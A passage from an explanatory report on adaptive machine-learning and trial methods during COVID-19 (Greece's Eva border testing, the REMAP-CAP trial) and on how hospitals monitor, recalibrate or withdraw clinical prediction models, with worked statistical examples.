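| Share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

These figures come from the preprint. *Nature* published the study in September 2021, and the press release on Scimex, *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), gives the same 1.85 and range of 1.25 to 1.45.

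Eva's advantage shrank in October because there were fewer travellers, so Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. The choice of whom to test matters less when a larger share can be tested. The October advantage over the three statistical policies is also only about one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

The team used inverse propensity weighting to estimate how many infections random testing would have found. Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive from country X and 6,000 from country Y. Eva tests 80% of the travellers from X and finds 16 infections, and tests 10% of those from Y and finds 2. Random testing with the same 1,400 tests would cover 20% of each group, so it would find 4 infections among travellers from X (16 × 0.2/0.8) and 4 among those from Y (2 × 0.2/0.1). The total is 8, compared with Eva's 18.

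This works because the software picked people at random within each type, so the travellers it tested were representative of those it didn't. Border guards tested another 0.6% of arrivals on their own judgement, and the team left those tests out. The method also depends on exploration, because if Eva had tested nobody from country Y, there would be no infections to scale up. The estimate is unstable when few people are tested, since one more infection found among travellers from country Y would add two to the total for random testing. The team dropped the most extreme weights for this reason.

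Inverse propensity weighting counts infections found among the travellers who came, and assumes the same people would have come under every policy. It can't show how many people in Greece avoided infection. The team also compared Eva only with the alternatives it chose. A simpler adaptive rule, such as testing more people from any country with several recent positives, might have done nearly as well, but the team did not publish such a comparison.

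Part of Eva's advantage came from having better data than the other policies. The team trained models on two weeks of national cases, deaths and testing figures to predict which countries' travellers had a prevalence above 0.5%. Their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing, and adding the name of the country raised them only to 0.62. For many countries, official case counts lagged the trend among travellers by about nine days, and German visitors, at least, were younger than the German population. But the test used Eva's own estimates as the true prevalence, and errors in those estimates would also have lowered the AUROCs.

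Officials also used Eva's estimates, along with other considerations, to decide when to require a negative test before travel. The team calculates that this let officials act nine days earlier than the public figures would have allowed, which kept out additional infected travellers equal to about 7% of the number Eva caught.

### REMAP-CAP

REMAP-CAP is a platform trial, which tests many treatments within one permanent organisation and can add or drop them without starting a new trial. According to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*, its founders conceived it after the 2009 influenza pandemic, and it has recruited patients with severe pneumonia since 2016. The trial groups treatments into "domains", such as antivirals or steroids, and one patient can take part in several. *Arguing for Adaptive Clinical Trials in Sepsis*, published before COVID-19, describes a plan to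 fit enrolment into ordinary care, in which a doctor entering treatment orders in the electronic record could choose to let the trial assign the treatment at random.

The trial's protocol already included a "pandemic mode". When COVID-19 arrived, the investigators activated it and opened new domains. *Operationalisation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 trials* reports that the number of sites grew fivefold. The first patient in the domain for drugs that calm the immune system enrolled on 25 March 2020.

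In an ordinary trial, each patient's chance of getting each treatment stays fixed. In response-adaptive randomization, the chances change as outcomes come in. The oldest version, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, sets the chance of getting a treatment equal to the current probability that it is the best one. Suppose 14 of 20 patients survive on a new drug and 10 of 20 on the standard one. If the trial began with no opinion about either drug, the probability that the new one is better is now about 90%, so the next patient has a 90% chance of getting it. Many trials use a gentler rule:

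chance of the new drug = Pᶜ / (Pᶜ + (1 − P)ᶜ)

P is the probability that the new drug is better. Setting c to 1 gives Thompson's rule, and setting it to 0 gives an even split. With c at 0.5, the next patient in the example has a 75% chance of getting the new drug.

REMAP-CAP's protocol allowed the chances to change in this way. Staff did not know the current chances, so they could not guess which drug was ahead. The trial had no fixed size. The statisticians analysed the data at regular intervals, and a comparison ended when the probability that one treatment was better, or that two were equivalent, passed a preset threshold.

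*Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Derde, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results from 133 hospitals in nine countries. The main outcome was how many days out of 21 a patient was alive and did not need a machine or drugs to support breathing or circulation. Patients who died in hospital counted as −1. An odds ratio above 1 means treated patients did better than the control group, who got none of the three drugs in the title.

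| Treatment | Patients | Died in hospital | Median days without support | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tocilizumab | 943 | 33.6% | 7 | 1.46 (1.13–1.87) |
| Sarilumab | 483 | 32.7% | 9 | 1.50 (1.13–2.00) |
| Anakinra | 365 | 39.7% | 0 | 0.99 (0.74–1.35) |
| Control | 406 | 36.9% | 0 | 1 |

On 19 November 2020, less than eight months after the first patient enrolled, tocilizumab passed the threshold for superiority and the investigators closed the control group. New patients then got one of the active drugs, so the investigators could compare the drugs with each other. They stopped that comparison on 9 April 2021 because anakinra was worse and tocilizumab and sarilumab seemed equivalent. The probability of equivalence was above the required 90% at the planned analysis but fell to 85% once all the data were in, because sarilumab then looked slightly better than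 tocilizumab.

It is hard to say how much changing patients' chances of being assigned each treatment contributed to this. Each hospital chose which treatments to offer, so group sizes depended on more than the adaptive rule. A trial with fixed chances could also have closed its control group once one drug had proved better.

### Objections to adaptive randomization

Statisticians have argued about the method for decades. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, quote one critic who advises anyone offered it to "Just Say No". Much of the distrust goes back to a 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, in newborn babies with failing lungs. After each outcome, the rule shifted the odds towards the treatment doing better. The only baby given conventional treatment died, and all 11 given ECMO survived. Few doctors found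 the result convincing with one baby in the control group, and researchers ran a second trial with fixed chances. Later trials have often avoided this problem by requiring a minimum number of control patients before the chances start to change.

Chance results early in a trial can also push patients towards the worse treatment. In simulations of a two-treatment trial with up to 200 patients, Thall and colleagues found that Thompson's rule had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. Robertson and colleagues reply that this result applies to one rule under particular conditions, and that critics often use it to judge dozens of different methods. Their reply is fair, but it means a team has to simulate its own design before it can promise patients better odds.

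Unequal groups are also less informative. If 200 patients split 180 to 20, the estimated difference between the treatments has about three times the variance it would have with an even split. The trial then needs more patients, some of whom will get the worse treatment. Some newer methods find the split that minimises treatment failures while keeping the trial's power to detect a difference fixed.

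The objection most relevant to a pandemic is that patients' chances of survival change during the trial. In an invented example, a useless drug gets lucky early on, so the rule favours it later, when better general care has halved the death rate:

| | Control group | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 40 of 100 die | 40 of 100 die |
| Autumn | 4 of 20 die | 36 of 180 die |
| Whole trial | 37% die | 27% die |

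The drug made no difference in either season, but the totals suggest that it cut deaths by a quarter. Comparing patients only within the same period removes the error.

REMAP-CAP's data show how large such shifts can be. *Repurposing of drugs targeting the cytokine storm induced by SARS‐CoV‐2* gives the deaths from the trial's first report, which covers roughly the period before the control group closed. Of 350 patients on tocilizumab, 98 (28%) died, compared with 36% of the control group. Subtracting these patients from the final total leaves 593 later patients on tocilizumab, of whom 37% died. A naive comparison of the later patients with the earlier control group would have found no benefit.

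Derde and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating a separate effect for every two-week period. They cite research in which such adjustments caused little bias, and advise caution with the unadjusted death rates. The adjustment relies on the drug helping about as much, relative to no drug, in the winter as it had before. This could not be checked because no control patients remained, although the comparison with concurrent controls before November already favoured tocilizumab.

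In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry (2025) argues on ethical grounds that a trial should use its results so far to guide treatment, because treating a patient well inside a trial matters as much as treating one well afterwards. In his simplest example, two treatments each have an unknown success rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Splitting patients evenly gives an average success rate of 50%. The best adaptive strategy gives 56% with four patients and 65% with 100, when the maximum possible is 67%. Berry's consulting firm helped to design REMAP-CAP, so he is not neutral, but the arithmetic is correct. The example assumes that each outcome is known before the next patient arrives and that the success rates don't change, and neither was true of COVID-19.

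### Why such systems are rare at the bedside

Thompson's method is now popular in machine learning, but Robertson and colleagues find that few clinical trials use it or similar methods, and Berry describes Bayesian trials as a small minority. Prediction models that guide their own data collection in routine care are even rarer.

Eva had an unusually easy outcome to learn from. Laboratory results arrived within two days, and selecting a traveller for testing did not affect whether they were infected. Hospitals often wait much longer to learn whether a prediction was right, and by then a feedback loop may have changed the outcome. REMAP-CAP avoided this feedback problem by assigning treatments at random, which let it measure each treatment's effect.

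Eva also controlled the decision it was learning about, which was whom to test. The Greek government could require a form from every household and a swab from anyone the software picked, and it supplied about 400 health workers and 32 laboratories. By contrast, a doctor can usually ignore a prediction model's advice. REMAP-CAP could assign treatments only to patients who were enrolled with consent, and enrolling them took a lot of organising. Huang, McVerry and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 (REMAP-COVID) trial*, describe how the first American site had to gain hospital leaders' support, build the trial into routine care, arrange remote consent and coordinate with other COVID-19 studies.

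Exploration also put little burden on travellers at the border, since an unnecessary test meant a swab and a day or two of isolation. Some Greek officials at first thought that testing apparently safe travellers was a waste, but the team won them over with charts of how uncertain the estimates were. In a hospital, exploration can mean a needless scan or a treatment that the model ranks second. It also requires many patients, and a single hospital may need months to see 500 patients of one kind, whereas Eva assigned about 5,300 tests a day.

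Hospitals could still use part of Eva's approach for decisions where doctors have no strong preference, such as which low-risk patients get a follow-up call. If a hospital chose some of these patients at random and recorded each patient's chance of being chosen, it could later use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how well other rules for choosing patients would have worked. This is rarely possible with ordinary records, because nobody knows how likely a doctor was to make a different choice.

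## How can a hospital tell that a model has stopped working?

A hospital can spot missing data or a surge in alerts within a day, but it can't tell whether a model's predictions have become less accurate until it knows what happened to the patients. This can take months, because outcomes are known late and it takes hundreds of patients to detect a modest decline. If doctors act on the predictions, the outcomes are also a misleading measure of accuracy unless the hospital corrects for the treatment or withholds the predictions for some patients.

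### What to watch

| What the hospital watches | How soon it can react | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or malformed inputs | Within a day | A broken data feed, a new code or a changed unit | Any change that leaves the records complete |
| The mix of input values | Days to weeks | Older or sicker patients, a new scanner | Whether the change makes the predictions worse |
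| Predictions and alerts | Days to weeks | A shift in scores or in staff workload | Whether the scores are right |
| Calibration and discrimination | Once outcomes arrive | Wrong probabilities, poor ranking | Whether treatment changed the outcomes |
| Effects on care | Months to years | Whether patients do better with the model | Why they do or don't |

The first check takes little effort and can catch serious faults. When the Boston hospital replaced its intensive care software, heart rates stopped arriving under their old code, so a daily count would have dropped to zero. The same check would have missed the problem in Southampton, where staff filled in the reason for the visit but wrote "unwell adult". Catching that would have required a check on the mix of reasons.

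None of the first three checks would have detected the effect of dexamethasone, because patients could arrive with the same measurements and get the same 4C scores as before, while fewer of them died. Hospitals using the Epic sepsis model, by contrast, could see the surge in alerts without waiting for outcomes, but they could not tell from the count how many were false.

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can calculate the O:E ratio and the AUROC. Many hospitals would also want to track the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, but it depends on how common the disease is. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found one proposal to divide it by the disease's prevalence, which gives a measure called lift. This only partly solves the problem, because lift also changes with prevalence.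 The invented test described earlier has a lift of 3.3 at the height of the epidemic and 7 afterwards, even though its sensitivity and specificity never changed.

The outcome delay is the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. For a prediction of death within 90 days, it is three months. For a diagnosis, the hospital can often shorten the delay by paying to have the diagnosis checked. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would read a random selection of the X-rays that the software had called normal, because nobody would otherwise notice its mistakes.

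Accurate predictions don't guarantee better care, so the last row of the table matters. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is unreliable, because other treatments and policies change too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which groups of doctors get the model and comparing their patients with those of the other groups. If patients do no better with the model, it may still be accurate. Doctors may be ignoring it, or there may be no effective treatment for what it predicts.

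Few teams have tested monitoring methods in working hospitals. Of the 39 publications that Andersen and colleagues found by late 2023, about a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Nine described a method that had been tested or used in a clinic. Live testing is also uncommon in other industries. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 publications that present a monitoring approach or tool in any field, and only nine of those evaluated it on a live system.

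### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the first wave of COVID-19 to test whether monitoring a model's performance would reveal that its patients had changed. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken between 2016 and 2020, and a network that detects 14 findings such as pneumonia. From March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs became much more common and fewer people came in with other illnesses, and radiologists could easily see both changes.

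The network's average AUROC hardly changed. The team also ran a monitor that doesn't require outcomes. It compares X-rays from two periods, using a compressed description of each image and the network's 14 outputs. A statistical test measures the difference between the two sets, then shuffles the images between them many times to see how often a difference as large occurs by chance. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

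So performance alone did not reveal the change in patients. But the stable AUROC may also mean that the network still worked, which matters more to a hospital deciding whether to keep a model than whether its patients have changed. The AUROC is not completely reliable, though, because it averages 14 findings, none of which is COVID-19. The "correct" answers also came from a program that extracts them from radiologists' reports, and it could have become less accurate when a new disease appeared in those reports.

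A hospital that checks a sample by hand can also be misled if the sample no longer matches its patients. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a tool gives false alarms for 8% of men and 25% of women, and the hospital accepts a rate of up to 10% overall. Each month it checks 90 men and 10 women, the same mix as its patients, and finds a rate of 9.7%. If women later make up 90% of its patients, the real rate will be 23.3%, but the audit will still show 9.7% until somebody changes the sample. By monitoring the tool's inputs, the hospital could detect this shift and update the sample.

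Such monitors need a lot of data. Kore and colleagues gradually added X-rays of men to one of two sets of images. With 4,000 images in each set, the monitor detected the change when the added X-rays made up 40% of the set. With 500 images, it missed the change even at 50%. Detecting COVID-19 took only 500 images per set, probably because the disease changed the X-rays far more. Sensitivity also varied between groups, for reasons the team could not explain. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 set off the monitor, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65.

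A drift alarm can also go off for a change that doesn't affect the model's outputs. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026), using two public chest X-ray networks. Each network converts an image into 1,024 internal numbers and combines them into 18 outputs, so many changes in the internal numbers cancel out and leave every output the same. The team made six such changes. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

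The team then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in the predicted probabilities best indicated how much the errors in those probabilities grew, while one of the measures based on the internal numbers best indicated the loss of AUROC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a monitor. The networks were not very accurate on these images even before the alterations, so the figures may differ for a model good enough to deploy.

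### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots a measurement over time and sets off an alarm when it crosses a limit. Suppose a hospital uses a model on 50 patients a week, of whom five (10%) normally die. The simplest chart plots each week's deaths separately. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here means an alarm at 12 deaths. If the death rate rises to 15%, only about one week in 16 will have 12 or more deaths, so the hospital may wait months for an alarm.

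The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses from week to week. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the formula:

Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Xᵢ is this week's number of deaths and μ₀ is the normal number. K is an allowance for chance, usually half the increase that the hospital wants to detect. The sum U starts at 0 and can't go below it, so a run of good weeks can't hide a later rise in deaths. The alarm goes off when U exceeds a limit, H.

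In the example, μ₀ is 5. The hospital wants to detect a rise to 7.5 deaths a week, so K is 1.25. It sets H at 8.

| Week | Deaths | Deaths − 6.25 | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 9 | 2.75 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.75 | 7.75 |
| 8 | 9 | 2.75 | 10.5 (alarm) |

No week came near 12 deaths, but the chart raised an alarm in the sixth week of the increase. With a lower H, it would have raised the alarm sooner but would also raise more false alarms. Statisticians usually choose H by its average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm.

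A chart of deaths alone would also react to a week of unusually sick patients, even if the model had predicted their deaths correctly. To monitor calibration, the hospital has to compare each outcome with the prediction. Franck and colleagues do this by testing the model's probabilities against a distorted version of them:

g(x) = δxᵞ / (δxᵞ + (1 − x)ᵞ)

Here x is the predicted risk, δ multiplies the odds, and γ makes the predictions more or less extreme. If both are 1, the predictions stay the same. A hospital worried that its model underestimates risk might set δ to 2 and γ to 1, which doubles every patient's predicted odds of dying. For each patient, the chart divides the probability of the actual outcome under the distorted prediction by its probability under the model's own prediction, then adds the logarithm of the result to a running total.

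A predicted risk of 10% becomes 18% when the odds double. If the patient dies, the chart adds log(0.18/0.10), or about 0.60. If the patient survives, it subtracts 0.10. The death of a patient whose predicted risk was 80% adds only 0.11, because that death was already likely. The method needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital could use it on a commercial model whose workings are secret. However, Franck and colleagues demonstrated it on pictures of animals and vehicles, not on patients.

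In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) tried a related CUSUM chart on stored records from a San Francisco hospital. Their model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery and was trained on patients from before the pandemic. They began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The sum started to climb in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the mix of surgical patients was different, and some patients had had COVID-19. The team couldn't tell from the chart which of these was responsible.

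### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A hospital that tests its model every day will eventually get a false alarm. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent because each uses only that day's patients. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and over a year it is practically 100%. If the tests share patients, for example because each covers the previous month, the chance grows more slowly.

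CUSUM charts have the same weakness in a milder form. A high limit makes false alarms rare, but a chart that runs long enough will eventually raise one. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, an anytime-valid monitor that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%.

The monitor places imaginary bets that something has changed. For each new outcome, it finds where the result fell within the range that the model predicted, and ranks this position against those of earlier patients. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets on the ranks that have been common so far, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having £20, so the monitor raises an alarm when its stake has grown 20-fold.

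Suppose the software bets 60% of its money on the upper half of the ranks and 40% on the lower half. Its money is multiplied by 1.2 if the next result is in the upper half and by 0.8 if it is in the lower half. If the model hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1. If the model starts to go wrong and 80% of results land in the upper half, the money typically grows by about 11% per patient, from £1 to £20 after about 30 patients.

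In practice detection takes longer, because nobody knows in advance when the change will begin. The software divides its £1 among bets that start at every possible patient, and the bet that starts with the t-th patient gets a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). A bet that starts with the 1,000th patient gets about a millionth of a pound, so it has to grow 20-million-fold to reach £20. At the same growth rate, that could take about 165 patients instead of 30, and this delay is the main drawback of a guarantee with no end date.

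Farran compared the monitor with seven others on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with a change after 2,500 observations. Three of the results show the trade-off. Delays are given as the average number of observations after the change began.

| Monitor | False alarms before the change | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that starts small and spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
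| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |

ADWIN, an older method that compares recent data with earlier data, was faster and had fewer false alarms. But its low false alarm rate applies only to these 2,500 observations and isn't guaranteed over a longer run. At 50 patients a week, a sudden change would take about 11 days to detect with PITMonitor and four days with ADWIN. A change that starts small and spreads would take 38 weeks with PITMonitor and just over two weeks with ADWIN. A hospital that checks its model for a year or two might reasonably prefer ADWIN, tuned on the hospital's own past data. Tuning matters, since a version of CUSUM with default settings raised a false alarm in 99.6% of the streams.

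PITMonitor also detects only changes in calibration. It would not raise an alarm for a model that was badly calibrated from the first day and stayed that way, and it can raise one for a model whose calibration improves.

### How many patients it takes

No method can avoid the need for enough patients. Suppose 10% of patients normally have an event, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 15%, using a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of patients it needs is

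n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. With 0.10 and 0.15, n is about 315. At 50 patients a week, collecting them takes over six weeks, and then the hospital has to wait for the last outcomes.

| Rise in the event rate | Patients needed | Weeks at 50 a week | Weeks including a 30-day outcome delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 86 | 2 | 6 |
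| 10% to 15% | 315 | 6 | 11 |
| 10% to 12% | 1,855 | 37 | 41 |

A doubling of risk is easy to detect, but detecting a 20% rise takes most of a year. Checking repeatedly instead of once would require even more patients. In Munich, surgery was disrupted for about two months and 22 patients died, so a monitor based on deaths could easily have raised its alarm after the usual patients had returned. In a fast-moving emergency, hospitals have to rely more on checks that don't need patient outcomes, even though those checks can't show that a model is wrong.

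### When an average hides a decline

A model can fail for a small group of patients while its overall results look normal. Suppose a model is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a minority group, and predicts that 10% of each group will die. In the majority, 90 patients die, as predicted, but in the minority 20 die instead of 10. The overall ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) is 110/100 = 1.1, which chance could easily explain, while the minority's ratio is 20/10 = 2, which chance would rarely produce.

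The hospital will find this only if it checks the minority separately, and each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter test for each group limits that risk but needs more patients, and small groups have few. If a group makes up a tenth of the 50 weekly patients, collecting 315 patients from that group takes 63 weeks.

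*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares monitoring methods on a simulated model that predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. The model was made worse after the 500th patient. One monitor checked how often the model's positive and negative predictions were right overall, and another did so in groups chosen beforehand. A third checked whether the predicted risks had become too extreme in any of those groups. The third was consistently the most likely to detect the decline, and its advantage tended to be larger when the decline was small or affected fewer patients. However, its alarms are harder to interpret because a small error present from the start can also trigger them.

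Such monitors can check only groups the hospital can identify. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of a program that screens for diabetic eye disease and does worse on images from lower-quality cameras. If nobody records the type of camera, the hospital can't check those patients separately, and it may not know the group exists.

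### When doctors prevent what the model predicted

If a warning leads to treatment and the treatment works, the warning looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this distortion in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's positive predictive value appeared about 65% lower than it really was, and its sensitivity about 40% lower, although the model had not changed.

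A monitor becomes unpredictable if it ignores how doctors' responses to a model's warnings change patient outcomes. In the readmission simulation, such a monitor was sometimes the first to raise an alarm, because the share of correct warnings fell as soon as doctors began acting on them. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues did this for nausea after surgery by leaving out anyone who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, so their AUROC is a poor guide to the model's performance across all patients. Their calibration is still informative if, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' choice of whom to treat was unrelated to who would have had the event without treatment. It can also be informative if that choice was biased, as long as the bias stays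 the same over time. The method works less well the more doctors trust the model. In simulations where risk rose mainly among high-risk patients, high trust substantially delayed the alarm because nearly all the patients whose outcomes could have revealed the problem had been treated.

Another remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which the Greek team used to evaluate Eva. A hospital would have to use its records to estimate each patient's chance of being treated. If doctors treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated flagged patients to weight.

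Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back:

corrected positive predictive value = observed value − CE / P(A)

CE is the change in the event rate that the model caused, and P(A) is the share of patients with an alert. In the invented hospital described earlier, the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 40 of those 100 would die without treatment, and treatment saves 20. The observed value is therefore 20%. The model lowered the death rate among all 1,000 patients by 2 percentage points, so CE is −0.02, and P(A) is 0.1. The corrected value is 0.20 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.40, which matches the 40 in 100 flagged patients who would die without treatment. If the hospital wrongly believed that treatment had saved 30 patients, it would get 50%, so the method depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. It also assumes that the model influences doctors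 only through its alerts.

The most reliable remedy is a hold-out set, a random sample of patients whose doctors don't see the model's prediction. The software still calculates the prediction, so the hospital can compare it with outcomes that the model did not influence. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that in many settings hospitals have no good alternative. Even if a hospital records every treatment, patients who had a prediction but no treatment are not a fair substitute for a random sample. A hold-out set also lets the hospital measure whether patients do better when their doctors see the predictions.

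The objection to a hold-out set is that the hospital withholds information that might help a patient. Ansari and colleagues think this becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on a model and its use is the standard of care. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, reply that without a hold-out set the model may become less accurate for everybody, including patients whose risk it then underestimates. They also point out that patients in the hold-out set can still get every treatment. Asking for volunteers would better respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients. Withholding predictions from whole hospitals chosen at random would let each doctor treat all patients alike, but care would then depend on where a patient lives.

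The objection is strong for a model that a trial has shown to save lives, but much weaker for most models in use, because nobody knows whether their predictions help patients and a hold-out set is one of the few ways to find out. Withholding predictions from a smaller share of patients also makes the test slower. If the hospital with 50 patients a week withholds predictions for 5% of them, it will take more than two years to collect 315 patients. At 20% it takes about seven months, but four times as many patients go without a prediction each week.

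## When should a model be recalibrated, retrained or switched off?

If a model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, a hospital can usually recalibrate it by changing one or two numbers. Retraining makes sense when risk has changed for some kinds of patient but not for others, but it needs data from many more patients and can introduce new errors. A hospital should switch a model off, at least temporarily, if patients would do better without its advice.

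### From no change to withdrawal

Most recalibration uses the formula

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

where p is the model's prediction, p′ is the corrected prediction, and logit p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. To correct only the intercept, a hospital leaves b at 1 and changes a, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Changing b, the slope, also makes the predictions more or less extreme. The overfitted Hu model, with its average calibration slope of 0.32, would need a b of about 0.32.

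| Choice | What changes | What it needs | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | Evidence that the model still works | Any error |
| Correct the intercept | a | Dozens of recent events | Predictions that are too extreme, poor ranking |
| Correct intercept and slope | a and b | More events, among patients at both low and high risk | Poor ranking |
| Refit some or all predictors | The weights | Often hundreds of events, and more for each extra predictor | A missing predictor |
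| Replace the model | Everything | A full development dataset and a new validation | Bad records |
| Withdraw the model | Staff no longer see its predictions | Another way to make the decision | The need for a prediction |

As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUROC stays the same. Recalibration therefore could not have fixed the original Epic sepsis model's poor discrimination in Michigan, where its AUROC was 0.63.

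When a model's inputs are faulty, the inputs need fixing. After the Boston hospital's new software changed the code for heart rate, the solution was to match the old and new codes. Recalibrating a model to a broken data feed may make its predictions right on average, but they will go wrong again once the hospital repairs the feed. When the patients differ from those the model was built on, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* recommends simple updates for small differences and larger updates for substantial ones. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* says researchers should measure a model's performance on the new patients before updating it.

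### When a disease becomes rarer

Suppose 20% of tested patients have a disease, and later only 5% do. If P(X|Y) has not changed (label shift), every patient's odds shrink by the same factor:

- old odds: 0.20/0.80 = 0.25
- new odds: 0.05/0.95 = 0.053
- correction factor: 0.053/0.25 = 0.21

A patient with a predicted risk of 40% has odds of 0.67. Multiplying by 0.21 gives odds of 0.14, which is a risk of 12%. In the recalibration formula, a is log 0.21, or −1.56, and b stays at 1.

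For this correction, the hospital needs only a good estimate of the new prevalence. If it found 50 cases among 1,000 patients, the true prevalence could plausibly be from 3.8% to 6.5%, so the corrected risk could be from about 10% to 16%. With ten cases, the estimate would be too uncertain to make the correction reliable.

Correcting a model's intercept fails when a treatment has changed only some patients' risk. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of death for 400 patients, 200 of them mainly because they need oxygen and the other 200 mainly because they are old. A new drug halves the risk for patients on oxygen and does nothing for the rest. Now 40 patients in the first group die and 80 in the second, or 30% overall. Correcting the intercept changes every patient's predicted risk to 30%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) is 1. But the real risk is 20% in the first group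 and 40% in the second.

Changing the slope as well doesn't help, because any formula based only on p gives patients with the same p the same corrected risk. If doctors act on risks above 35%, they will now overlook 200 patients whose risk never changed. The hospital has to refit the weight for oxygen, which should fall by 0.98 in this example. If only some of the patients on oxygen get the drug, the developers also have to add the drug as a predictor.

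### Finding the smallest update that is enough

A full refit always matches the recent patients at least as well as a simple correction does, but some of the improvement may be overfitting. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose three comparisons to guard against this:

1. Compare the full refit with the original model. If the refit isn't significantly better, keep the original.
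2. Compare the refit with an intercept correction. If the refit isn't significantly better, correct only the intercept.
3. Compare the refit with a correction of intercept and slope. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the correction. Otherwise, use the refit.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under the refitted model, allowing for the extra parameters the refit adjusts. Following this order keeps the chance of an unnecessary update close to 5%, although it was slightly higher in small samples.

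The team tried the procedure on three models:

| What the model predicts | New patients | Event rate, old and new | Update chosen | AUROC, original and refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer that is probably harmless | 278 | 20%, 49% | Intercept only | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Death within six months of a brain injury | 822 | 24%, 34% | Full refit | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Serious bacterial infection in children with fever | 2,019 | 13%, 11% | Full refit | 0.76, 0.77 |

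The team applied the prostate model, developed on hospital patients, to men whose cancer was found by screening. Its predictions were far too low, and the correction multiplied the odds by 13. The shortcut from the previous example, which uses the change in the event rate alone, would have multiplied them by about four, which is too little. It is safer to estimate the correction from the new patients' predictions and outcomes. Refitting the seven predictors produced an overfitted model with a calibration slope of 0.86, even though 136 of the men had harmless cancer, about 19 for each predictor. Refitting on only the first 100 men gave a slope of 0.76.

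In the brain injury example, the death rate rose by ten percentage points, but the original model's average prediction was still right because its predictors already captured the new patients' higher risk. A change in the event rate alone is therefore not enough reason to correct the intercept.

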